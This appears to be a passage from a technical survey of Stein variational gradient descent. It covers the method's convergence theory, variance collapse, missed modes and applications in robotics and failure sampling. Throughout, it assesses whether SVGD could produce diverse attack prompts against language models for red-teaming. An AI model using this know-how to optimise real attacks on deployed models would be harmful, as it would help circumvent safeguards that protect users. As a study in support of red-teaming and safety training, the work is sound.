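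This is a fairly easy case, though, because the two bell curves overlap. At the lowest point between them, the density is still 37% of its height at the smaller peak. The density may fall much further between attack modes. If the reward falls from 0.9 to 0 between two modes and β is 0.1, the density falls by a factor of about 8,000, assuming p_ref stays the same. Particles can also stay far apart without leaving the first mode, for example if they are ten different long sums.

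Langevin sampling gets its variety from random noise. Each point follows

x → x + ε ∇log p(x) + √(2ε) ξ

where ξ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution at every step. With ε = 0.1, a point at 0.5 in the example moves to 0.45 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.447. The noise is about nine times as large as the move towards the peak, and the point never settles. Over many steps, however, the places it visits follow the target density closely if ε is small.

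Liu, Mackey and Oates show that the distribution of a Langevin point, like that of SVGD particles, follows the steepest descent of the KL divergence, but with the unrestricted direction ∇log p(x) − ∇log q(x). The Langevin noise spreads points out of crowded places, which has the same effect as the −∇log q(x) term, so that term never has to be calculated. SVGD avoids the same calculation with the kernel. The noise also lets a single Langevin point eventually sample a whole density, while a single SVGD particle only climbs to a peak. But a Langevin point crosses a valley by chance, which can take extremely long if the valley is deep.

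SVGD's advantage is that it produces a small, settled set of points. In the test with two peaks, its particles estimated averages about as well as the same number of exact random samples, or better. Liu and Wang also compared 100 SVGD particles with 100 parallel Langevin chains on a classification task with 581,012 examples. SVGD generally did best and the parallel chains came second. That comparison measured how well the fitted models predicted, so it doesn't show which method finds more modes.

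### What the theory guarantees

The strongest guarantees are for infinitely many particles, which have a smooth density. *Stein Variational Gradient Descent as Gradient Flow* (Liu, 2017) proves that, in this case, the KL divergence never rises and falls at a rate equal to the squared KSD. Since the KL divergence can't go below zero, it can't fall by more than its starting value, so the squared KSD averaged over a run of length t is at most that starting value divided by t. Liu's result is for continuous movement, but *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (Korba, Arbel and colleagues, 2020) proves that separate steps also lower the divergence if they are small enough.

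We can't infer much from an average over the run about where the particles end up. In *Quantitative Local Convergence of Mean-Field Stein Variational Gradient Flow*, Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) point out that the KSD could stay small for a long time and then rise. They give the first general convergence rates for the final state, but only when the starting density is already close to the target, and in a space that wraps around at its edges. The rates depend on the kernel: smooth kernels like the Gaussian one above are very slow to correct fine differences from the target, so they suggest kernels with a sharp point at distance zero.

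The central argument no longer applies with a finite number of particles, because the KL divergence from a smooth target to a finite set of points is infinite and so can't fall steadily towards zero. Liu, Mackey and Oates explain that the update still makes sense because the change in the divergence under a small move involves only averages over the particles, which are finite. But Liu showed that the update doesn't minimise any function of the particles' positions, so, unlike in ordinary hill-climbing, there is no overall score that must improve at every step.

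Researchers have still proved that the particles approach the target as n grows. The first rate came from *A Finite-Particle Convergence Rate for Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2022), which bounds the KSD by a constant times 1/√(log log n). This rate is so slow that going from 100 particles to a million lowers the bound by only about a quarter. Banerjee, Balasubramanian and Ghosal (2024), in *Improved Finite-Particle Convergence Rates for Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, improved the rate to 1/√n, under which the same increase lowers the bound by a factor of 100. Independent random samples converge at the same rate, so this is probably about the best one could hope for.

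The bound of Banerjee and colleagues holds only for an average over the run, and the number of steps must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of particles, so 100 particles would need about 10,000 steps, up to a constant factor. They note that a small KSD isn't always enough to show convergence, because particles might drift to infinity while the KSD shrinks. They prove that this doesn't happen for the time-averaged distribution of a particle.

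*Uniform-in-time Propagation-of-Chaos for Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (Balasubramanian, Banerjee and Korba, 2026) bounds how far a set of n particles can be from the path that infinitely many particles would take, for runs of any length. The general bounds shrink very slowly as n grows, like 1/√(log log n) or a power of 1/log n, depending on the kernel and the measure of distance. For a limited set of averages, the bound shrinks like 1/√n when the target and the kernel have a special form. These are upper limits on the error, so real runs may do much better.

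*Stein Variational Gradient Descent as Moment Matching* (Liu and Wang, 2018) shows that even a small set of particles, once they stop moving, gives exactly the right average for certain functions, which depend on the kernel and the particles' final positions. For a Gaussian target and the kernel 1 + x · y, these functions include the ones that determine the mean and variance, as long as there are more particles than dimensions. In the two-particle example, the particles would stop at −1 and 1 with this kernel, which gives exactly the right variance. The Gaussian kernel gets other averages right, but not the variance.

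None of these results establishes how many modes a small set of particles will find, which is what matters for red-teaming. An equal mixture of two bell curves of width 1, centred at −3 and 3, has mean 0 and variance 10, but so does a single wide bell curve centred at 0, so matching the mean and variance doesn't guarantee that the particles have found both modes. The KSD can also fail to detect a missing mode. If ten particles have settled around the peak at 3 and none are near −3, the other peak barely affects the gradients around 3, as in the earlier example. Attraction and repulsion then nearly cancel, and the particles stay where they are with half of the density missing.

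## When does repulsion fail to keep particles apart?

SVGD's particles can collapse in two ways, although papers that use the method often credit its repulsion with preventing mode collapse, as *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) does. The particles can bunch up inside a mode, which researchers call variance collapse, so that ten prompts are all nearly the same long sum. Or they can spread out well inside one mode and never reach the others, so that ten quite different long sums leave the French numbers and the suggested answers untested. Variance collapse gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, but particles can miss whole modes even in one dimension.

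### Why repulsion weakens in many dimensions

Zhuo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, blame the bunching on repulsion that shrinks as dimensions are added while attraction doesn't. To see why, suppose two particles differ by δ in each of d coordinates, so that their squared distance is dδ². With the usual Gaussian kernel, one pushes the other along each coordinate by

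(2/h) · δ · exp(−dδ²/h)

before the division by n. A small h makes the exponential tiny, and a large h makes 2/h tiny. The best compromise is h = dδ², which gives a push of 2/(e · d · δ), where e is 2.718. So even with the best bandwidth, the push along each coordinate falls in proportion to 1/d. A particle's own gradient has no such factor. For a standard normal target it is −x in each coordinate, whether there are two coordinates or two million.

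With a fixed bandwidth, repulsion fails because the kernel's exponential shrinks towards zero as particles get farther apart. *Variational and Monte Carlo Methods for Bayesian Inversion of Dynamic Subsurface Flow* (2026), which uses SVGD to infer underground conditions, attributes its own collapse to having a few particles so far apart in many dimensions that the kernel values and the repulsion almost vanish. The median rule widens the kernel to keep its values up, but the repulsion comes from the kernel's slope, which gets shallower as the kernel widens.

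Zhuo and colleagues prove similar bounds for less idealized cases. If the particles are normally distributed, for example, the upper bound on the repulsion falls roughly as 1/√d, where d is the dimension. They also ran SVGD with 50, 100 and 200 particles on standard normal targets of increasing dimension. Early in the runs, the repulsion was weaker in higher dimensions, while the attraction stayed about the same. The final particles had the right mean but too little variance.

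### A prompt with 81,920 coordinates

A prompt of 20 tokens, with an embedding of 4,096 numbers for each token, gives a particle with d = 81,920 coordinates. Suppose there are ten particles, one of them differs from a neighbour by 1 in every coordinate, and this is also the median distance. The median rule then sets h to 81,920/log 10, or about 35,600, and the kernel value is 1/10. The neighbour's push along each coordinate is

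2 log(n)/(nd) = 2 × 2.303/(10 × 81,920) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶

again before the division by n, which applies to the attraction as well. If the target is a standard normal and the particle is 1 away from the centre in every coordinate, its own gradient is 1 per coordinate, about 180,000 times as strong as the push. Even if all nine neighbours pushed in the same direction, the gradient would be about 20,000 times as strong. A better bandwidth hardly helps, since the best possible one gives 9 × 10⁻⁶.

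The example assumes a standard normal target, which no real prompt has. It also uses a difference of 1 per coordinate, which is large for token embeddings, but the scale matters little. If the coordinates differed by 0.01 and the density were rescaled to match, the push and the density's gradient would both be 100 times stronger. The assumption that the particles differ in every coordinate matters more. If they differed by 1 in only 50 coordinates, the push along those 50 would be about 1,600 times stronger. The real density might also be much flatter than a standard normal in most directions, which would weaken the attraction.

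### How much variance is left

Even when the push is weak, the particles bunch up only until repulsion balances attraction, because repulsion gets stronger as they approach each other. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for its version of the update that a set of particles close to total collapse is unstable, because repulsion there outweighs attraction.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing the High-dimensional Bias of Kernel-based Particle Inference Algorithms*, calculate where that happens for a standard normal target with more dimensions than particles. They assume that the particles end up about equally far apart, and they set the bandwidth so that the kernel value between any two is 1/e. For a particle at x, before the division by n:

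1. Its own gradient is −x, with a weight of 1.
2. The other particles' positions add up to −x, because the average of all the particles is 0. Their gradients therefore add up to x, and with a weight of 1/e they contribute x/e.
3. The pushes from the other particles add up to n · x/(e · d · v), where v is the variance of the particles in each coordinate.

The three contributions cancel when

v = n/(d(e − 1))

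For ten particles and 81,920 coordinates, v is about 0.00007, while the target's variance is 1, so the particles' standard deviation is less than 1% of the target's. The formula is a limit for large n and d and may be inaccurate for ten particles, but the same balance with Liu and Wang's median rule gives an even smaller variance, log(n)/d, or about 0.00003. For two particles in one dimension, log(n)/d is 0.69, as in the earlier example. Under the median rule, going from 10 to 1,000 particles would only triple the variance.

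The problem appears in the first step of the calculation, where, with ten particles, a particle's own gradient has a weight of 1/10 and nothing cancels it. With infinitely many particles, that gradient would have no weight, and the gradients of the others would mostly cancel. In *Understanding the Variance Collapse of SVGD in High Dimensions*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) also trace the collapse to the attraction term. They compare SVGD with a procedure that has the same repulsion but averages the attraction over the target itself. That procedure gets the variance right, but averaging over the target is rarely possible in practice.

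The 2019 paper identifies two causes that do harm only together. SVGD's estimate of the attraction is noisy, with a squared error that grows in proportion to d, and SVGD keeps using the same particles, so the error never averages out. Removing either cause restored the variance in the paper's tests, even when only ten particles supplied the repulsion. But reducing the noise requires a number of extra particles that grows with d, and avoiding reuse requires redrawing the particles at every step, which takes computation that grows with the square of the number of steps.

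Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Particle-based Variational Inference with Preconditioned Functional Gradient Flow*, report these variances for a standard normal target and the usual kernel:

| Dimensions | Variance of the SVGD particles | True variance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

From 20 to 60 dimensions, the variance is about 7/d, where d is the number of dimensions. *Stein transport for Bayesian inference* (2024) also finds that SVGD severely underestimates the variance in high dimensions.

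Dong and colleagues attribute this failure to the choice of kernel. With a linear kernel such as 1 + x · y, SVGD reached a variance of 1.01 in 20 dimensions. But the linear kernel needs more particles than dimensions and, like a very wide Gaussian kernel, can't fit several separate modes. With fewer particles, setting the update to zero gives an average variance of (n − 1)/d, or about 0.0001 for ten particles and 81,920 coordinates. So for prompts, the linear kernel would bunch the particles almost as badly as the usual one.

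More particles wouldn't remove every problem caused by high dimension. Chizat and colleagues find that, even with infinitely many particles, their convergence guarantee weakens exponentially with dimension unless the target also becomes smoother. This finding depends on their conjecture that the rate they prove is the best possible.

### Projections and groups of variables

If repulsion fails because the kernel measures distance over too many coordinates, one fix is to use fewer. Gong, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, calculate each coordinate of the update from a separate kernel that compares particles only by their positions along one line. On a standard normal target, the variance of their particles stayed about right as the dimension grew, while the variance under ordinary SVGD collapsed.

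The particles and the target need to differ a lot along the chosen lines, and finding such lines is itself a difficult optimisation problem. Gong and colleagues search for them by gradient steps from a random start. With one line per coordinate, a 20-token prompt would need 81,920 lines of 81,920 numbers each, or 6.7 billion numbers in total, as many as the weights in a small language model.

Another variant projects the particles onto subspaces with a few dimensions each. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, its variance stayed between 0.97 and 1.01 from 20 to 100 dimensions. They also tried a mixture of four bell curves in 100 dimensions. The energy distance from the target, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.035 with projections and 0.396 with ordinary SVGD. That is a large improvement, but energy distance reflects both bunching and missed modes, so we can't tell from it how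 many of the four modes the particles found.

Projections suit targets that differ from the starting density in only a few directions. This might be true of prompts, if a few directions in embedding space determine whether an attack works. But the sampler would have to find those directions from the reward's gradients, and the directions may differ between attack modes.

Zhuo and colleagues use groups of variables instead. In many problems, each variable depends directly on only a few others, called its Markov blanket. A pixel, for instance, depends mostly on the pixels next to it. Their method, message passing SVGD, updates one variable at a time with a kernel that covers only that variable and its blanket. On square grids of up to 100 variables, the repulsion no longer shrank as the grid grew. When they removed noise from ten photographs with 50 particles, the average quality score was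 32.09 decibels, against 31.58 for ordinary SVGD. However, the particles only have to be right within each group, so combinations of distant variables can still be wrong.

*Stein-based Optimization of Sampling Distributions in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2025) describes a similar weakness in a swing-up control task that can be solved by swinging up on either side. An SVGD controller with one kernel over the whole problem found only one of the two solutions, while the paper's own method kept both. The paper suggests that the kernel caused the collapse.

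Text doesn't divide into groups nearly as well. A language model's probability for a token depends on all the earlier tokens, and the judge's score depends on the tested model's reply to the whole prompt. *Augmented Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2023) removes the need to know the groups in advance, but that helps only if small groups exist. Even if each token depended only on its two neighbors, a group would contain three tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, or 12,288 in total.

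A repair that takes less computation is to use one kernel for the attraction and a different one for the repulsion. *Convergence aspects of hybrid kernel SVGD* reports better variances in high dimensions without extra computation, but proves that the particles no longer converge to the target, even with infinitely many of them. This matters less to a red team than to a statistician, because the red team needs several distinct attacks that work and can check each one with the judge, even if the share of particles in each mode is slightly wrong.

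None of these repairs would help much with sparse rewards, where the judge gives 0 to nearly every prompt. The repairs change how the particles share gradients and repel each other, but the reward has no gradient in a region where it is always 0. The log-density gradient there comes only from the reference model, so even if repulsion worked, the particles would spread over ordinary text.

### Modes that no particle reaches

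*Annealed Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) compares SVGD with an annealed version on targets with several separate peaks. The annealed version flattens the target at first and then gradually restores it.

| Target | Ordinary SVGD | Annealed SVGD |
|---|---|---|
| Five bell curves on a line | The one nearest the start | All five |
| 16 bell curves in a 4 × 4 grid | The four nearest the start | All 16 |
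| Five bell curves in 100 dimensions, 5,000 particles | One | All five with two of three schedules |

In the one-dimensional example, every particle ended up in the mode nearest the starting point. High dimensionality can't be the cause there, and the bandwidth doesn't seem to be either. D'Angelo and Fortuin tried six fixed bandwidths from 0.001 to 100, and the median rule, on another mixture of Gaussians, and the particles reached only the neighbouring modes in every case.

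The attraction can't lead a particle to a distant mode because the gradient contains almost no information about it. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) gives the reason for a mixture of two densities p₀ and p₁:

∇log p(x) = w₀(x) ∇log p₀(x) + w₁(x) ∇log p₁(x)

The weight w₀(x) is the probability that a sample found at x came from p₀, and w₁(x) is the same for p₁. Near either mode, that mode's weight is nearly 1. Take the earlier example of two bell curves of width 1, centred at −3 and 3, but suppose the one at −3 has 99% of the total probability. The gradient at 2 is 0.996, compared with 1 if the other mode didn't exist. A particle there would climb to 3 and stay, even though nearly all of the probability is around −3.

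The repulsion depends only on where the other particles are, so it pushes a particle away from its neighbours whether or not there is another mode in that direction. It also fades quickly with distance, and at 3√h the kernel value is exp(−9), or about 0.0001, so the push is negligible. The median rule sets the bandwidth from the particles' current spread, so if they all start in one mode, the bandwidth is about the size of their cluster rather than the distance to the next mode.

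Repulsion can still carry particles over a low barrier between modes, as it did in Liu and Wang's test with two overlapping bell curves. On a line, a particle can leave a cluster in only two directions, so it has a good chance of moving towards another mode. In 81,920 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of any particular mode, with a typical cosine of about 1/√81,920, or 0.0035. A particle pushed out of a cluster would most likely leave the region of working prompts without getting noticeably closer to another such region.

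Even when SVGD finds several modes, the particles may not divide between them correctly. In another test by D'Angelo and Fortuin, most particles went to the mode closest to their starting positions, regardless of how much probability it had.

### Very narrow kernels

A wide kernel blurs the gradients of distant particles together, but with ten particles a very narrow kernel is no better because, as explained earlier, each particle then climbs to the nearest peak. Would a narrow kernel work better if there were enough particles to fill every gap?

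Carrillo, Skrzeczkowski and Warnett (2026), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent Dynamics for Highly Concentrated Kernels*, answer this for infinitely many particles. They let the bandwidth shrink to zero and make the kernel taller at the same time, so that its total weight stays the same. In the limit, a particle at x moves with velocity

q(x) · (∇log p(x) − ∇log q(x))

where q is the density of the particles. The part in brackets is the ideal direction, the one that the Langevin method follows without a kernel. But SVGD multiplies it by q(x), so particles move quickly where there are many of them and very slowly where there are few. If the particles form a bell curve, those three standard deviations from the centre move about 90 times more slowly than those at the centre would for the same value in the brackets.

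This makes it harder to find new modes, because the first particles to arrive near one are nearly alone and would climb it extremely slowly. The total flow into the new mode would also be small because few particles are there to move.

Carrillo and colleagues couldn't prove that this limiting process reaches the target in the long run. They proved that it does, at an exponential rate, for a modified kernel that is stronger where the target density is low. What happens in general when the number of particles grows while the bandwidth shrinks is also an open problem. In practice, a set of prompts can't come close to this limit, because halving the bandwidth in d dimensions takes about 2ᵈ times as many particles to keep the gaps filled.

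### Annealing and noise

Annealed SVGD multiplies the attraction term by a number γ that rises from 0 to 1 during the run. This flattens the target from p to p^γ, which has the same effect as strengthening the repulsion. Repulsion dominates at first and spreads the particles out, and then attraction gathers them around nearby peaks. Because γ ends at 1, the final steps use the true target.

Flattening makes the valleys between modes shallower. In the earlier example, the density between two modes was lower by a factor of about 8,000. At γ = 0.1, it is lower by a factor of only about 2.5, which is small enough for repulsion to carry particles across.

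The schedule for γ makes a big difference. When D'Angelo and Fortuin raised γ at a constant rate, the particles in the 100-dimensional test still collapsed to one mode. They got better results from a steeper rise, which leaves more of the run for either exploring or converging, and from repeating the rise several times. With repeated rises, a red team could save the working prompts at the end of each cycle and still have them if the particles later lost a mode.

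These tests are easier than red-teaming because a mixture of bell curves slopes towards a peak from every point, so a particle that wanders far enough will find a slope to climb. With sparse rewards, there is no such slope outside the modes, and flattening the distribution doesn't create one. The particles would have to land inside a mode by luck, which is plausible for many particles spreading over a plane but much less so for ten particles in 81,920 dimensions. Because the flattening also applies to the reference model, the particles could drift towards gibberish, where the judge's scores are least reliable.

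In *Long-time asymptotics of noisy SVGD outside the population limit*, Priser, Bianchi and Salim (2024) add a small Langevin step (gradient plus noise) to each SVGD update. In ordinary SVGD, if every particle sits exactly on the same peak, none of them moves. The noise breaks up such a cluster. They prove that if the run is long enough, the particles get arbitrarily close to the target distribution as their number grows. In their tests on standard normal targets, the variance of the noisy SVGD particles approached the correct value of 1 as particles were added. With ordinary SVGD, the variance fell towards zero as dimensions were added.

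The proof assumes step sizes that shrink towards zero and a smooth target whose density falls off roughly as fast as a bell curve. The target can have several modes, but the proof gives no rate of convergence, and Priser and colleagues leave open how much noise to add. The missing rate matters because noise carries particles across a valley between modes only by chance, and the average wait grows exponentially with the drop in log-density. If the reward falls from 0.9 to 0, the wait is about 8,000 times longer at β = 0.1 and about 10³⁹ times longer at β = 0.01. The noise would therefore spread out bunched particles long before it moved any of them to a second mode.

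*Branching Stein Variational Gradient Descent for sampling multimodal distributions* (2025) also uses randomness to explore more of the space, in this case by randomly branching particles. It targets strongly isolated modes, which ordinary SVGD often has trouble finding, according to the paper.

When rewards are sparse, random moves have the advantage of not needing a gradient. A noisy particle on a plateau keeps moving and might eventually hit a working prompt, though this is close to guessing. It would be better to start SVGD with at least one working prompt from each known mode. In D'Angelo and Fortuin's tests, particles mostly stayed in the mode where they started, so the known modes would probably survive, but the search would be unlikely to add new ones.

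## Where has SVGD found diverse inputs, including inputs that make a system fail?

SVGD's clearest successes in finding varied inputs come from robotics, where it has produced sets of different movements and sets of situations that resemble a failure. No published work seems to apply it directly to attack prompts for a language model, though such work might exist under another name, since some papers call the method Stein variational inference. The closest work runs SVGD on soft prompts, which are continuous vectors used in place of tokens, or on distributions over discrete choices, but not to find attacks. For now, the evidence comes from work on robots, images and molecules.

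### Keeping the whole set of particles

Statisticians mostly use particles to estimate averages. An engineer can instead treat each particle as one candidate solution and keep the final set. Suppose V(x) is the cost of a robot's path x, such as its length. The target density is then

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(−V(x)/T)

where p₀(x) says how plausible the path is before you consider its cost, and T is a temperature. This is the reward-tilted density with −V as the reward, p₀ as the reference model and T as β. To search for failures, you replace −V with a measure of how badly the system does.

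The modes might be paths that pass an obstacle on the left and paths that pass it on the right. The robot can check every path in a simulator, so, as with prompts, having the wrong proportion of particles in each mode does little harm.

### From one robot failure to a training set

*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) is the closest analogue to red-teaming because it uses SVGD to turn a single robot failure into a set of similar situations for retraining. The robot plans with a neural network that predicts how an action will change the relations between objects. For instance, if the robot moves a bag of groceries to a table, the network should predict that the groceries end up on the table too.

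The robot detects a failure when the relations it observes after an action differ from those its network predicted. It then rebuilds the scene in a simulator and repeats the action. If the simulation ends with the same relations as the real world, the network's prediction was wrong, and simulated examples can help correct the network. Otherwise, the simulator doesn't match reality, and the robot doesn't try to learn from the failure.

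One failure is too little data to retrain a large network, so the method creates 20 examples:

1. Each particle is a scene, described by the positions and orientations of the objects. SVGD moves the particles towards scenes that have the same relations as the real scene had just before the failure.
2. Each scene then gets a second particle, which holds the settings of the failed action, such as the direction and distance of a push. SVGD moves these particles towards settings for which the network's prediction is most uncertain.
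3. The simulator runs each action in its scene, and the network trains on the results.

Both SVGD runs use the Gaussian kernel and the median rule. Their gradients come from the network, so the simulator doesn't have to supply any and runs only in the last step. The second run looks for uncertainty rather than failure, so the network may already predict some of the 20 outcomes correctly. The method also needs a failure to start from. The equivalent for a language model would be to take one working attack and generate diverse variants of it for safety training. This would probably cover a known attack mode better but might not find a new one.

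Huang and colleagues tested the method on a task in which the robot organises three, five or seven objects on a table. They used three networks, each trained beforehand on 40,000 simulated actions, and ran 300 trials per method.

| Method | Points2Plans | Stow-GNN | Binary-Pred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11% | 10% | 8% |
| 20 more untargeted examples | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| 2,000 more untargeted examples | 16% | 15% | 12% |
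| Making a new plan after a failure | 24% | 21% | 19% |
| Examples from independent hill-climbing | 45% | 44% | 38% |
| Examples from rejection sampling | 53% | 51% | 41% |
| Examples from SVGD | 86% | 80% | 72% |

Much of the gain comes from targeting the failure at all, since 2,000 untargeted examples added only four or five percentage points. But SVGD also beat independent hill-climbing on the same objective by 34 to 41 points. Rejection sampling, which draws random candidates until they meet the objective, also beat hill-climbing but took far longer than hill-climbing or SVGD.

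The SVGD examples were the most varied, with a standard deviation of 0.673 metres in their action settings, compared with 0.523 for rejection sampling and 0.347 for hill-climbing. The hill-climbing examples were less varied than the original training data, which had a standard deviation of 0.415. SVGD's scenes also stayed closer to the failure, with 96.2% of their relations matching it, compared with about 90% for the other two methods.

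The networks trained on SVGD's examples also did better on unfamiliar scenes. In a second task, where the robot moved several objects in one container, Huang and colleagues retrained the network on scenes with three objects and tested it on scenes with seven. It succeeded 71% of the time when retrained on SVGD's examples, 23% on those from rejection sampling and 18% on those from hill-climbing. A real robot succeeded at the table task about 80% of the time, though with only ten trials for each number of objects.

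Huang and colleagues attribute hill-climbing's poor results to mode collapse. That may be right, but a standard deviation doesn't show how many modes there are, so it can't establish this. The two methods may also differ in more than the repulsion term. SVGD set its step sizes with Adam, a widely used optimiser, while the description of the baseline mentions only stochastic gradient descent. Running SVGD without the repulsion term would better test whether repulsion explains the difference in results.

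### Counting distinct robot plans

Li and Chalvatzaki (2026), in *Globalized Constrained Stein Variational Inference for Diverse Feasible Robot Motion Planning*, count modes. They look for several different plans that all obey strict rules, such as never touching an obstacle. Their method, SteinSQP, adds a good deal to SVGD. Each step solves a small optimisation problem to make the particles obey the rules, and the test for accepting a step favours keeping the particles spread out. If a particle keeps breaking a rule, the method replaces it with a slightly altered copy of one that obeys the rules.

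In one of Li and Chalvatzaki's five tasks, a robot pushes a box to a target. They use 16 particles with 32 coordinates each. They define a plan's mode by which face of the box the robot touches and which way the box turns, and they also measure the average distance between working plans. They compare SteinSQP with CSVTO, an earlier variant of SVGD, and with IPOPT, a standard optimiser that they ran separately from each of the same 16 starting points.

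| Method | Plans that work | Distinct modes (median of ten runs) | Average distance between working plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteinSQP | 100% | 2.0 | 3.36 |
| IPOPT, independent starts | 51% | 2.0 | 1.50 |
| CSVTO | 45% | 2.3 | 2.37 |

SteinSQP's plans all worked and were on average more than twice as far apart as IPOPT's, but they covered no more modes. As with Tava's ADR, the average distance can change a lot without any change in the number of modes.

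In three other tasks, the independent starts also ended at distinct solutions, and Li and Chalvatzaki say that SteinSQP's advantage there is speed. On the task of throwing a ball into a basket with a robot arm, SteinSQP took 2.6 seconds and IPOPT took 283. But SteinSQP moved all its particles at once on a graphics processor, while IPOPT ran its 16 searches one after another on an ordinary processor. The speed advantage would be smaller for a red team that can run many independent searches in parallel.

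Repulsion made the clearest difference in the remaining task, where the particles had to spread over a ring-shaped region according to a known density. All 88 independent starts ended at the single best point, while SteinSQP's particles matched the density closely. The density has only one peak, so this result shows that repulsion can keep particles apart within a mode, but not that it can find new modes.

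SteinSQP's plans for pushing the box were more varied, but its best plan was worse than IPOPT's, with an objective value of 0.06 compared with about 0.0000001 (lower is better). For a red team, this would matter only if the slightly worse prompts stopped working.

### Letting each particle follow its own gradient

Corso, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Particle Guidance*, keep SVGD's repulsion but drop its averaged attraction. They work with diffusion models, which generate an image or a molecule by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. At each step t, the model supplies the log-density gradient of a blurred version of the data, with less blur as the steps go on. Particle guidance generates n samples together and moves sample i in the direction

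∇log p_t(x_i) − α_t Σ_j ∇_{x_i} k_t(x_i, x_j)

The first term is the diffusion model's usual gradient for that sample. The second pushes the sample away from the others, and α_t sets how strongly. SVGD would replace the first term with a weighted average of all the samples' gradients. Corso and colleagues show that, for one choice of repulsion, this is nearly the only difference between the two updates.

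They give two main reasons for avoiding the average. First, an ordinary diffusion model can reach every mode in a limited number of steps, because the heavily blurred density at the start has no deep valleys to trap a sample. That guarantee depends on each sample following its own gradient, so it doesn't cover SVGD, which averages gradients across samples and tends to settle in a few modes near its starting points. Second, when they tried SVGD on images, the results were blurry and no more diverse. This makes sense if one image's gradient would add a dark edge where another's would add bright sky, since the average suits neither image.

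Another difference may matter even more. Independent samples from a good diffusion model already have roughly the right spread, so the repulsion only has to stop them from repeating one another. In SVGD, the repulsion has to create all the spread, and it often fails to do so when there are many dimensions.

The choice of distance strongly affected how well particle guidance worked. Corso and colleagues tested it on ten equally likely bell curves arranged in a circle. Ten independent samples hit 6.5 of the curves on average, and it would take about 29 to hit them all. With ten samples, particle guidance found nearly nine curves when it used straight-line distance and consistently found all ten when it used the angle around the circle.

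They saw something similar with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They generated four images per prompt and measured the distance between images using either the compressed pixels or features from a separate image-recognition model. The features gave more varied sets at the same quality, presumably because they reflect what an image shows. The strength of the repulsion also needed tuning, and four times the best value produced visible artefacts.

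For molecules, the aim was to find all the three-dimensional shapes a molecule is likely to take. The distance between two shapes was the difference in the angles around their rotatable bonds.

| Sampler | Known shapes found | Generated shapes close to a known one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 72.7% | 55.2% |
| Lower temperature, no repulsion | 73.3% | 66.4% |
| Particle guidance | 77.0% | 68.9% |

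The lower temperature alone gives most of the improvement in the last column, so the main benefit of the repulsion is probably the additional shapes found.

Repulsion also changes how often each mode appears. In a test with seven bell curves, the central one had 40% of the probability. When Corso and colleagues drew sets of ten samples and favoured diverse sets, its share fell to 13% and the average number of modes in a set rose from 4.9 to 5.9, a change that would usually suit a red team.

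### Sampling failures without SVGD

Engineers who test robots, aircraft and vehicles have the same problem as red teams, because an optimiser tends to return one kind of failure again and again. Most of their solutions don't use SVGD. In an early example, Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, searched for conditions y, such as winds or broken power lines, that make a system fail. They sampled from

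p₀(y) · exp(J(y))

where p₀(y) is how likely the conditions are and J(y) is the cost of what happens under them. This is again the reward-tilted density, with β = 1. They ran many Markov chains in parallel. Each chain proposes random moves, in some versions guided by the gradient, and accepts or rejects them so that in the long run it visits conditions in proportion to the density. The chains don't repel each other, so their variety comes from the randomness and the different starting points.

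Dawson and Fan's method alternates between finding failures and improving the system's design against them. They compared it with ordinary gradient-based search on a power grid and on a group of drones that had to stay in contact. In both cases, the design improved with gradient search appeared to have no failures left, but 100,000 random tests revealed many. The failures found by their method's Markov chains accurately represented the worst cases.

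Random sampling leaves each candidate a little short of the best nearby point. Dawson and Fan found that ending the run with plain gradient steps noticeably improved the results without losing variety. It might also help SVGD to switch off the interaction between particles once they have reached different modes, so that each one follows its own gradient.

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) train a diffusion model to generate disturbances, such as errors in a vehicle's sensor readings, without needing gradients from the system. A simulator scores how close each disturbance comes to causing a failure. They retrain the model on the disturbances that came closest, then repeat with a stricter threshold for closeness each time, until only disturbances that cause a failure meet it.

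They compared this with adaptive stress testing, which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning to cause likely failures. They collected 1,000 real failures by random simulation and measured coverage as the share of these that had at least one generated failure nearby.

| System | Method | Disturbances that cause failure | Coverage of real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
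| Lunar lander | Diffusion-based sampling | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 autopilot | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 autopilot | Diffusion-based sampling | 69% | 98% |

On the lander, the reinforcement-learning attacker had the higher success rate but missed nearly all the failures, much like the language-model attackers described earlier. The lander fails in two modes, drifting left or drifting right. The F-16's disturbances showed no separate modes, so the attacker's low coverage there seems to come from its samples clustering within a single mode. Few red teams could measure coverage this way, because collecting the 1,000 lander failures took two billion simulations.

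Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, adding errors to its estimate of a nearby vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 simulations. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of its 300 test runs, and diffusion-based sampling in about 3%, or nine runs. The diffusion model was trained on only 1,000 simulations, compared with 100,000 for the lander, which may explain much of the gap.

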